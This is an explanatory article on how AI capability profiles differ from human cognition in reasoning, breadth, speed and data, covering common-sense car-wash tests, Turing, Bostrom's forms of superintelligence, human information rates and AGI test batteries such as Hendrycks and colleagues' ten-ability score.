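# How AI capability profiles differ from human cognitive profiles in breadth, speed and access to data

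## What is compared and in what terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some things far better than any person and others worse than most people, so their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. Researchers who compare the two have to state which abilities they measure, which people they measure against, and whether "better" means sounder reasoning, competence in more subjects, faster work or access to more data. They repeatedly ask whether a general AI system could reason as people do while exceeding them in breadth, speed and access to data, and whether "human-level" describes a single target.

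### Proofs and errands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. He and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had produced 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language used to check the logic of proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the result a day later. Alpöge still had a large part in the proof, because he chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps that he could not yet fully explain, according to the newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Lean certifies only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody must also confirm that this statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.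 According to the second article, nobody outside the team was known to have reported doing so.

AI systems have done less well at everyday advice than at contest mathematics. In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several chatbots a much easier question: he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, so should he walk or drive? According to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), they told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

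A near-identical question about a car wash spread on social media in February 2026. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a test for the AI vendor Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, with a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". Five models gave the correct answer, "drive", every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose "drive", a higher rate than most of the models achieved but much lower than one might expect. Some models already answered correctly in early 2026, and later ones may do so routinely.

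A right answer to this question is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could answer "drive" either by taking account of where the car has to be or by favouring driving in all such cases. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for the difference with 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by a small edit. An unstated requirement applies in only one version of each pair. For example, the car has to be at the car wash if someone is going there to wash it, but not if they are going only to buy a gift card. The score is the share of answers that followed the requirement when it applied minus the share that followed it when it did not. Human raters scored 0.867 out of a possible 1, and nine of the ten models scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of the other trials it acted on one that was absent. The human score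 is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios stayed in the test.

The weakness extends well beyond cars. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but hide an impossible premise among the numbers, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. Because they kept items that had made a model fail, this figure does not estimate how often ordinary users meet the problem. They also found that models could often supply the missing common sense once the misleading task was removed, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but did not use it.

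The chatbots that Weeraman tried and the model behind the Riemann proof are months apart, so the contrast is between different systems at different times. It still shows why a single verdict of "smarter" or "less smart" than a person is of little use.

### Four comparisons

An AI system can differ from people in its *kind of reasoning*, which is how it gets from a problem to an answer and whether the features of a problem that help or mislead people affect it the same way. It can also differ in *breadth*, the range of tasks or subjects in which it reaches a stated level; in *speed*, the time it needs to finish a piece of work; and in *data*, the material it learned from and the material it can draw on while working. The material it can draw on includes whatever fits in its context window, the amount a model can take in at once while answering.

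Breadth, speed and access to data do not always go together. A pocket calculator adds and multiplies much faster than any accountant but has almost no breadth, so, as The Indian Express points out, it could not replace the accountant. A search engine gives access to more documents than anyone could read in a lifetime, but finding a document is different from working out what follows from it. A polymath has exceptional breadth but reasons much as other people do and reads at an ordinary human pace.

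The comparisons also affect one another. Speed depends partly on thinking, since a good strategy gets to the answer sooner, and partly on hardware and network connections. For that reason, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, leaves speed out of its list of mental faculties and recommends measuring it alongside all of them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks.) Access to data can also be mistaken for reasoning. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes, an exam written for people assumes that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. That assumption may be false for an AI system, so its high mark in a bar exam could reflect recall where a human candidate would have had to think.

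### Models, training and harnesses

Most of the systems in these comparisons are large language models or products built on them. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The Yale Review gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", after which words such as "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. To write a reply, the program selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

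The calculation passes through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple mathematical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. Training begins with text from web pages, books and video transcripts. The program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one more probable. After many repetitions the model can produce fluent language, but developers add further stages to make it a helpful assistant. In one of them, human workers pick the best of several responses, and more training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

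Another training stage uses problems whose answers software can check automatically, such as puzzles in mathematics and programming, and reinforces whatever led to a correct result. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, described this as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back and forth over it. The method suits mathematics well but is less useful for advice about errands, because a program can't easily check the answers. This may explain part of the gap in performance between the proof and the repair shop errand, though this is a conjecture.

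A trained model on its own turns text into more text. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, a way to act, and standing instructions that the user may never see. The car-wash question shows how much the harness can matter. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (February 2026) began with the observation that an interview-coaching product answered "drive" while every bare model tested answered "walk". In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when given only one structured set of instructions. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts written for a commercial product, it gave 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20.

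Researchers have to decide whether to score the bare model or the whole system, including its tools. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how its parts work and because people use the whole system. They concede that this has the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, start with the bare model and compare it with people who have no tools, but they recommend testing whole systems as well. Either choice is defensible, but comparing the score of a system that has a search engine with the score of people who don't is misleading unless the reader knows about the difference.

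### Profiles, baselines and jaggedness

A capability profile lists a system's scores on several abilities separately instead of merging them into one number. The abilities might be practical skills such as coding and writing. A cognitive profile is a capability profile whose abilities come from the study of human thinking, such as memory, reasoning and attention. Cognitive profiles benefit from a long research tradition, but Morris and colleagues warn that they can also tempt researchers to look only for human-like abilities and overlook skills that people lack.

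Interpreting a capability profile requires a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and access to tools as the AI system. For professional work, a sample of experts may be more useful. The choice of group can change whether a model appears better or worse than people. Wunderlich's 10,000 respondents answered one question by choosing between two buttons, with little reason to think hard, and more than a quarter wrongly answered that the owner should walk to the car wash. The trained volunteers who rated Li and colleagues' scenarios respected the hidden requirement in 96.5% of cases where it applied. A model that gets such problems right 80% of the time would score above the first group and below the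 second, although the two groups also answered different questions.

Jaggedness is the degree to which a system's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. People are uneven too. Most find it far easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. A machine with the same gap between the two tasks would be uneven but not jagged, even if it did both much better than people do. A machine that multiplied instantly but confused one face with another would be jagged. Morris and colleagues, who propose an index of jaggedness, call the concept "inherently anthropocentric" because a profile counts as smooth when it resembles the human one.

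### Where the words come from

Burnell and colleagues, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, report that the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They say Legg came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book he edited with Cassio Pennachin. The book's definition requires self-understanding, self-control and the ability to solve and learn to solve varied problems, but does not mention the human brain or speed, and definitions have continued to differ since.

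The observation behind "jaggedness" is older than the term. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that what people find hard can be easy for machines, and vice versa, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. High-level reasoning took comparatively little computation, while perception, which people find effortless, took a great deal.

The word "jagged" came into use through a 2023 study of office work, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks within AI's reach and others that seem similarly difficult outside it. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post about models that could solve complex mathematical problems but wrongly answer which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have seen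 it. O'Toole (2026) judges that he probably had, in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

Karpathy also wrote, as quoted by The Indian Express, that in the human brain many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are "highly correlated and improve linearly all together" from birth to adulthood. Individual people can still have uneven abilities if this is true. Someone can be better at languages than at geometry even though people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Measurements are needed to test whether the claim holds for people and fails for AI systems.

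### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theorists can consider whether human-like reasoning could be combined with greater speed, breadth and data, and what such a system could do, but theory cannot establish that anyone has built one. Researchers can use test batteries to compare an AI system with a group of people on the same tasks and find where the system scores above or below them. With scores from many models, statisticians can check Karpathy's claim directly by testing whether models that do well on one ability also tend to do well on others.

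Scores reveal little about how a model reached an answer. Controlled experiments reveal more, because researchers change one feature of a problem, as Li and colleagues did, and record whether a model's answers shift the way people's do. To compare speed, researchers time whole pieces of work, including any checking and correction a fast first draft needs. To compare learning data, they estimate how much language a child hears and how much text a model trains on, and examine how much each learns from it. Surveys record when experts expect human-level AI, and the definitions in their questions show whether the forecasts refer to the same thing.

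## Theory: human-like reasoning with greater speed, breadth and data

The argument that a machine could reason as people do, only faster and across more subjects, has three premises: reasoning is a procedure that one can describe without mentioning what carries it out, machines can run that procedure, and faster hardware makes them run it faster. On this argument, machines would also gain breadth, because a system that learns faster can cover more subjects in the same time, and because engineers can copy what one machine has learned to another. Most of the disagreement is about whether faster hardware does give faster reasoning, and whether a much faster reasoner that had read more would still use the human procedure.

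### Turing on machines and speed

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gave the classic case for separating a procedure from its hardware. It started from the "human computer", which then meant a person who calculated by following fixed rules on paper. In a digital computer, a store replaces the paper and the rule book, an executive unit performs the individual operations, and a control ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order.

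Nothing in this description requires electricity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have used wheels and cards. It could have carried out the same calculation as the Manchester machine of Turing's day, but Turing estimated that it would have been about 100 times slower, though still faster than a human computer.

Turing then argued more generally that a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can imitate any machine that jumps between definite states, so one design will do for every computing task, "considerations of speed apart". He admitted that the nervous system is not such a machine, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can have large effects. He replied that an imitation needs only to produce the right sort of output. That is enough for a test of outward behaviour, but it leaves open whether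 the internal procedure is the same.

Turing's test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He considered this a very strong objection to the game, and replied only that it would not matter if a machine could play well. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then gives 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that played well would have to hide its speed and accuracy in the same way, so the game is a poor measure of the advantages discussed here.

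### What "the same in kind" can mean

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically implemented.

A puzzle from Turing shows the difference. The solver must find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One solver tries 51, then 52, and so on. Another tries numbers at random. A third notices that the answer has to be a perfect square, which leaves seven candidates. All three arrive at 81, so they compute the same thing by different procedures. Each procedure could run in a brain or on a chip.

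"The same kind of reasoning" could refer to any of Marr's levels, but the useful meaning is the same procedure, which includes how a reasoner breaks up a problem, what shortcuts it takes and what errors follow from them. Requiring the same physical form would rule out computers by definition, while a calculator would count as reasoning like an accountant if only the answers had to match. It is difficult to tell whether two reasoners use the same procedure, because different procedures can give identical answers to every question asked so far.

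### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways an intellect could greatly exceed a human's. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, but is not necessarily faster or better at the work people can do. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom explains quality by analogy with the gap between people and other animals. He also argues that each form could eventually produce the other two, so the differences matter most for what a system can do directly.

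Only speed superintelligence fits the idea of human reasoning run faster. Bostrom relies heavily on hardware to argue that it is possible. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, while optical signals between processors travel about two million times faster. Computers can also use far more components than fit in a skull.

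The boundary between speed and quality is not sharp. A patient person with enough paper could in principle carry out any computer program by hand, but at one step per second, the work that a 2-gigahertz processor does in one second would take 63 years. An ability that looks like a different quality of mind might therefore consist of ordinary steps taken very fast. Bostrom's categories are not enough to determine which description is right in a given case. The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats his neglect of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with the book's argument.

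### From clock rates to thoughts

Turing estimated that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He concluded only that this gave a "margin of safety" for losses of speed that could arise in many ways. He thought the real problem was writing the program.

The losses can be large because a single thought takes many clock cycles. The time a thought takes is roughly the number of steps it needs, divided by the number that can run at once, times the duration of a step. Bostrom's ratio compares only the duration of a step. Suppose a computer needs 10,000 cycles to imitate one firing of a neuron. The advantage of ten million then falls to a thousand, even if there are enough processors to imitate every neuron at once. That condition is demanding, since a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion connections between them, according to *Will whole brain emulation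 matter for the AI transition?*.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and simulating it in detail. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at up to about five times the speed of a living brain. That is far less than a ten-million-fold speedup, though nobody has built such a system and the estimate could be badly wrong.

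Brain emulation is also the case where it is easiest to argue that a computer would reason by the same procedure as a human, since the simulation would reproduce whatever the brain does. A language model needs far less computation to produce its answers, but its developers did not copy its procedure from a brain. The speed of existing AI systems is therefore weak evidence about how fast human reasoning could run on a computer.

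The comparison also depends on the hardware measure. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains and computers by how much information they can move internally, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It puts the brain at between 0.18 and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS, up to about ten times the performance of the supercomputers of the time. A computer can have far faster parts than the brain and still be no better at moving information between them.

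### Ten bits per second

Measurements of people give another reason to doubt that the speed of the parts sets the speed of thought. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects estimates of how many bits of information people process per second in tasks such as typing, memorising and playing games. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits distinguish about 1,000 possibilities. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which gives the figure of 10 bits per second.

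An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters, so a rate based on the number of keys on the keyboard would be too high.

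Other activities give broadly similar results.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the computer game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

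The highest of these rates is about nine times the lowest, so "about 10" is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Part of the spread probably comes from the method, because the information in a word depends on how much context one uses to predict it. In a separate laboratory study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a narrower capacity, for selecting and prioritising what to process, at 3 to 4 bits per second.

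The senses take in far more information than people express in behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye transmits about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Sensory input is therefore around 100 million times greater than behavioural output. A single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person in these tasks.

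This last figure is a problem for the hardware premise, because if one neuron can match the rate of the whole person, the speed of neurons cannot explain why the person is slow. Zheng and Meister attribute much of the slowness to how the brain is organised. The senses process many signals in parallel, but people pursue only one line of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. This limit remains unexplained, but Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer an animal through its surroundings, where it can take only one path at a time.

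Zheng and Meister nevertheless predict that machines will excel at every task people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Their own evidence does not show that computing power alone would be enough. A computer that follows one line of thought at a time, as people do, could go through it faster. Following thousands of lines at once might bring much larger gains, but the computer would no longer be reasoning in quite the human way.

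The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski have objected to the 10-bit figure. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), they argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thinking but not for unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei gave The New York Times the examples of standing, walking and recovering from a trip (Zimmer, 2024). If he is right, 10 bits per second badly understates the whole nervous system's throughput. It remains a reasonable figure for typing, reading and deliberate choice, which are closer to what language models do, but it would be the wrong baseline for a robot that has to walk across a room.

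The figure also measures behaviour, so it gives little direct evidence about unexpressed thought. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that existing estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies, and leaves open whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs internally. Tests in which people memorise cards or inspect a cube separate taking in information from acting on it, and they still give low rates. This is evidence against a very large hidden stream, but does not rule it out.

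### A language model's output rate

The calculation for the typist also works for a language model. Assume that the model writes 100 tokens a second, that a token averages four characters of English, and that each character carries one bit. The output rate is then 100 × 4 × 1 = 400 bits per second, or 40 times the typist's. The first assumption matters most, because speeds vary widely between models and hardware. It would be a mistake to treat every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 as equally likely, just as it would be to calculate the typist's rate from the number of keys. Doing so would give almost 17 bits per token and nearly 1,700 bits per second.

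Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. If the same model produces 1,000 tokens of working and then a 100-token answer, the whole reply takes 11 seconds. The answer contains about 400 bits, so the useful rate drops to about 36 bits per second, slightly below human speech. Whether the working should count as output depends on the purpose of the comparison, though people's silent thinking does not count towards theirs.

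The typist is only copying. Turing reported that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. If these were binary digits and he worked for eight hours, he composed at no more than about 0.03 bits per second, roughly 300 times slower than a typist copies. Presumably he spent most of the day deciding what to write, since he could have written random digits much faster. Producing text quickly is therefore poor evidence of solving problems quickly, and measuring how much sooner a model reaches a correct result than a person does requires timing whole tasks.

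### What machines gain by copying

The argument for a machine advantage is stronger for passing on knowledge. Xie and Alanwar point out that two brains share no memory, so people can pass on what they learn only through speech, writing or other actions that someone else perceives. Each new doctor, for example, has to go through medical school. Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, which he assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. People would have to do that work only once, because a digital machine can be copied after it has been educated.

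Copying a trained model takes far less time than a person needs to learn. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at about 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fill 350 gigabytes, and a connection carrying 10 billion bits per second could copy them in under five minutes. This difference in size does not show that the model knows more, because much of what the weights store may be redundant. The brain also has spare capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that its connections could hold about 50 terabytes, some 10,000 times what it would ever need to store.

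Copying also allows many instances of one model to run at once. Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, the gap between sensory input and behaviour would be smaller. A thousand copies of a model come close to this, at least for work that can be split into separate pieces. *Superintelligence 5* lists further advantages described by Bostrom: developers can edit software easily without destroying the original, copies can have the same goals, and some kinds of AI could share memories.

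Current language models have only some of these advantages. All instances of a model start with the same weights, but what one instance works out in a conversation does not automatically reach the others. Somebody has to save it as text for them to read or include it in further training. Sharing it as text is a form of teaching, although a model can read the text much faster than a person can.

More instances do not bring a proportional gain either. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups also have to spend time communicating. One commenter on the summary claims that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists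 rose by about the same factor. He blames the way science is organised, but others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The claim is weak evidence because he had not put his analysis online. Either problem would still limit what a million artificial researchers could add.

A group of people is partly protected against error because its members have learned different things. Identical copies of an AI model lack much of that protection. Most of the models in Wunderlich's car-wash test never chose "drive", and a thousand copies of any one of those would probably have agreed on walking. Developers can give copies different instructions or train them further on different subjects, but combining what several separately trained models have learned is harder than copying one model.

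### When more data changes the procedure

Speed, copies and data could also change the way a system reasons, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. A system that has seen nearly every type of problem can recall a solution that a person would have to work out. In Marr's terms, the person and the system would compute the same thing by different procedures. Speed can have a similar effect. In Turing's digit puzzle, a computer can check every candidate in a moment, so it doesn't need the insight that the answer must be a perfect square.

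Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one further idea on average, while a few produce a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could also produce one. He did not claim that this was a convincing argument, and it is used here only to illustrate that adding more of something can change how it behaves.

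One reply to the objection is that people rely on recall too. Most adults remember that seven times eight is 56 rather than working it out. Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that chess masters remember positions as familiar groups of pieces, which novices have not learned. If an expert who recognises a position is still reasoning, it would be inconsistent to deny that a model is reasoning merely because it recognises more.

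A model can also answer only a limited range of questions by recall alone. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> possible strings of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones still outnumber those any training set could contain. A model that regularly answers new questions correctly must be adapting or combining what it has seen, and doing that well is a large part of what people mean by reasoning.

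This reply rebuts the claim that a well-read system only looks things up, but it does not show that the system mixes recall and reasoning as people do. The mixture matters when a familiar-looking problem contains an unfamiliar detail, because someone who relies on a remembered solution is more likely to miss the change than someone who has to work through the problem. People make this mistake too, as many of Wunderlich's respondents did. It is still unclear whether models make it on the same problems and about as often, but researchers can test this by altering familiar problems.

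We cannot work out by argument alone how much of a particular model's success comes from recall, how many steps it needs for a given thought, or how well a given job divides among its copies, because these depend on the system and the task. Turing's reasoning makes it plausible that a computer could run the human procedure if somebody wrote it as a program. Nobody has done so, and a network trained to predict text will not necessarily find the same procedure.

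## Test batteries: setting an AI system's scores against human scores

A test battery is a set of tests, each meant to measure a different ability. Researchers can give the same battery to people and to an AI system to see where the system does better or worse, even if they do not know how it reaches its answers. They first have to choose which abilities to test, which people to compare the system with, how much credit to give for exceptional performance and how to combine the results. These choices can affect the conclusion as much as the system's answers do.

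### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that groups narrow abilities into broad ones. Psychologists built the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow CHC theory to some extent.

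The battery covers ten broad abilities. Each contributes up to 10% of a total, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the AGI score.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, finding typos, writing an essay | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
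| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new information in a later session | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
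| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and comparing things quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. To test this, an examiner might teach the model a cipher, give it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then ask it in a new session to encrypt a message. Most people would remember something from the first session. The models could not, because their weights did not change after training and the earlier conversation was no longer in the context window.

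Developers can partly make up for a system's missing long-term memory by putting large amounts of material into the context window each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" because it uses strong working memory to hide the gap. It takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. A harness could also save notes and show them to the model later. Examiners would then have to decide whether the notes were part of the system or an external tool, and the rules for this part of the battery forbid external tools.

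Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think ordinary research and engineering will probably close every gap except this one, which needs a breakthrough. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

The 57% is the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025. A year later, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total is a poor guide to what the newest systems can do because no 2026 model has an official score.

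### How the score hides superhuman ability

The battery limits the credit for each ability. In history, for example, a system earns 1% if it is proficient in one of four subjects (European, US, world and art history) and the maximum of 2% if it is proficient in two or more, however much more history it knows.

The mathematics score is also capped. Full marks require solving contest problems for school students and some undergraduate probability and calculus. GPT-5 already had all ten points in 2025, so no later model could score higher, however good it was at research mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they want to measure abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. Their score can therefore show that a system lacks human breadth, but not how far a system exceeds it.

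The limit is most misleading for speed. The speed part has ten tests worth 1% each, and a system passes a test if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. GPT-5 passed reading, writing and simple arithmetic. It failed the other seven: searching for a pattern, comparing items side by side, reacting to one signal, choosing between several, spotting small differences, judging which of two things is larger, and moving a mouse pointer.

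According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 was much faster than people at text and mathematics but slower at some tasks with sound, images or a computer screen. It also sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks, and the battery includes that delay in its timing. A model that reads a thousand times as fast as a person but moves a pointer half as fast earns one point for reading and none for the pointer, just as it would if it read only slightly faster than a person. A Speed score of 3% therefore means that GPT-5 reached the human standard on three tests out of ten, not that it was slow.

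Newer systems may do better at controlling a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's 2026 model, with an updated harness, completed tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as users had experienced with GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares the model with an older AI system, so it does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would pass the pointer test.

Full marks are also harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. One test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the missing shape in a grid by working out the rule behind it. A system gets full credit only if it reaches the 90th percentile of a human population, a level that nine out of ten people in that population do not reach. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything in the battery, which is more than having a degree. They do not give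 a total for a sample of graduates. If a typical graduate scored 76%, GPT-5's 2025 score would be three-quarters of that person's total, though it is only just over half of full marks.

### Three ways to combine the same results

Rules for combining the results are easier to compare when each of GPT-5's scores is a percentage of the maximum for that ability. In the order of the table, the percentages are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their average is 57 and their minimum is 0. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is also 0 because one score is 0.

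In an average, a high score on one ability offsets a low score on another. This is reasonable if the abilities are useful separately. A system that translates documents, for example, does not need a sense of rhythm. The minimum score suits work that requires every ability at once, because the weakest ability limits the result. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% on their own average with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile beside the total.

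Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on the generalised mean. One raises each score *s* to a power *p*, averages the results, and then takes the *p*-th root:

M<sub>p</sub> = [(s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n]<sup>1/p</sup>

This is the ordinary average when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Lower values of *p* give more weight to low scores. Fourati averages M<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He used a slightly different set of scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

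Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although one of its scores is zero. He replaces zeros with a very small positive number to keep the formula working. The size of that number has a large effect on the result, and there is no way to test which size is right. With GPT-5's final scores, replacing the zero with one-millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while using one-hundredth gives about 39%.

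The rule for combining scores also determines which improvements appear important. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30% of the maximum, its average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54%. Fourati defends his measure partly by arguing that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test. This is weak support because the test results are shares of puzzles solved, while 24% and 58% are combined scores for ten abilities.

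### Percentiles in place of points

Burnell and colleagues propose a test battery that shows where an AI system falls in the range of human scores. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

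Examiners first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, and an independent organisation should check them. They should also be kept private so that they cannot enter a model's training data. The examiners then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. Finally, they work out an overall score for each faculty and find the percentage of people that the system beats. If it outscores 840 out of 1,000 people on attention, it is at the 84th percentile for that faculty.

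Percentiles have a clear meaning on any test, but they have a ceiling. Once a system outscores everyone in the sample, further improvement doesn't raise its percentile.

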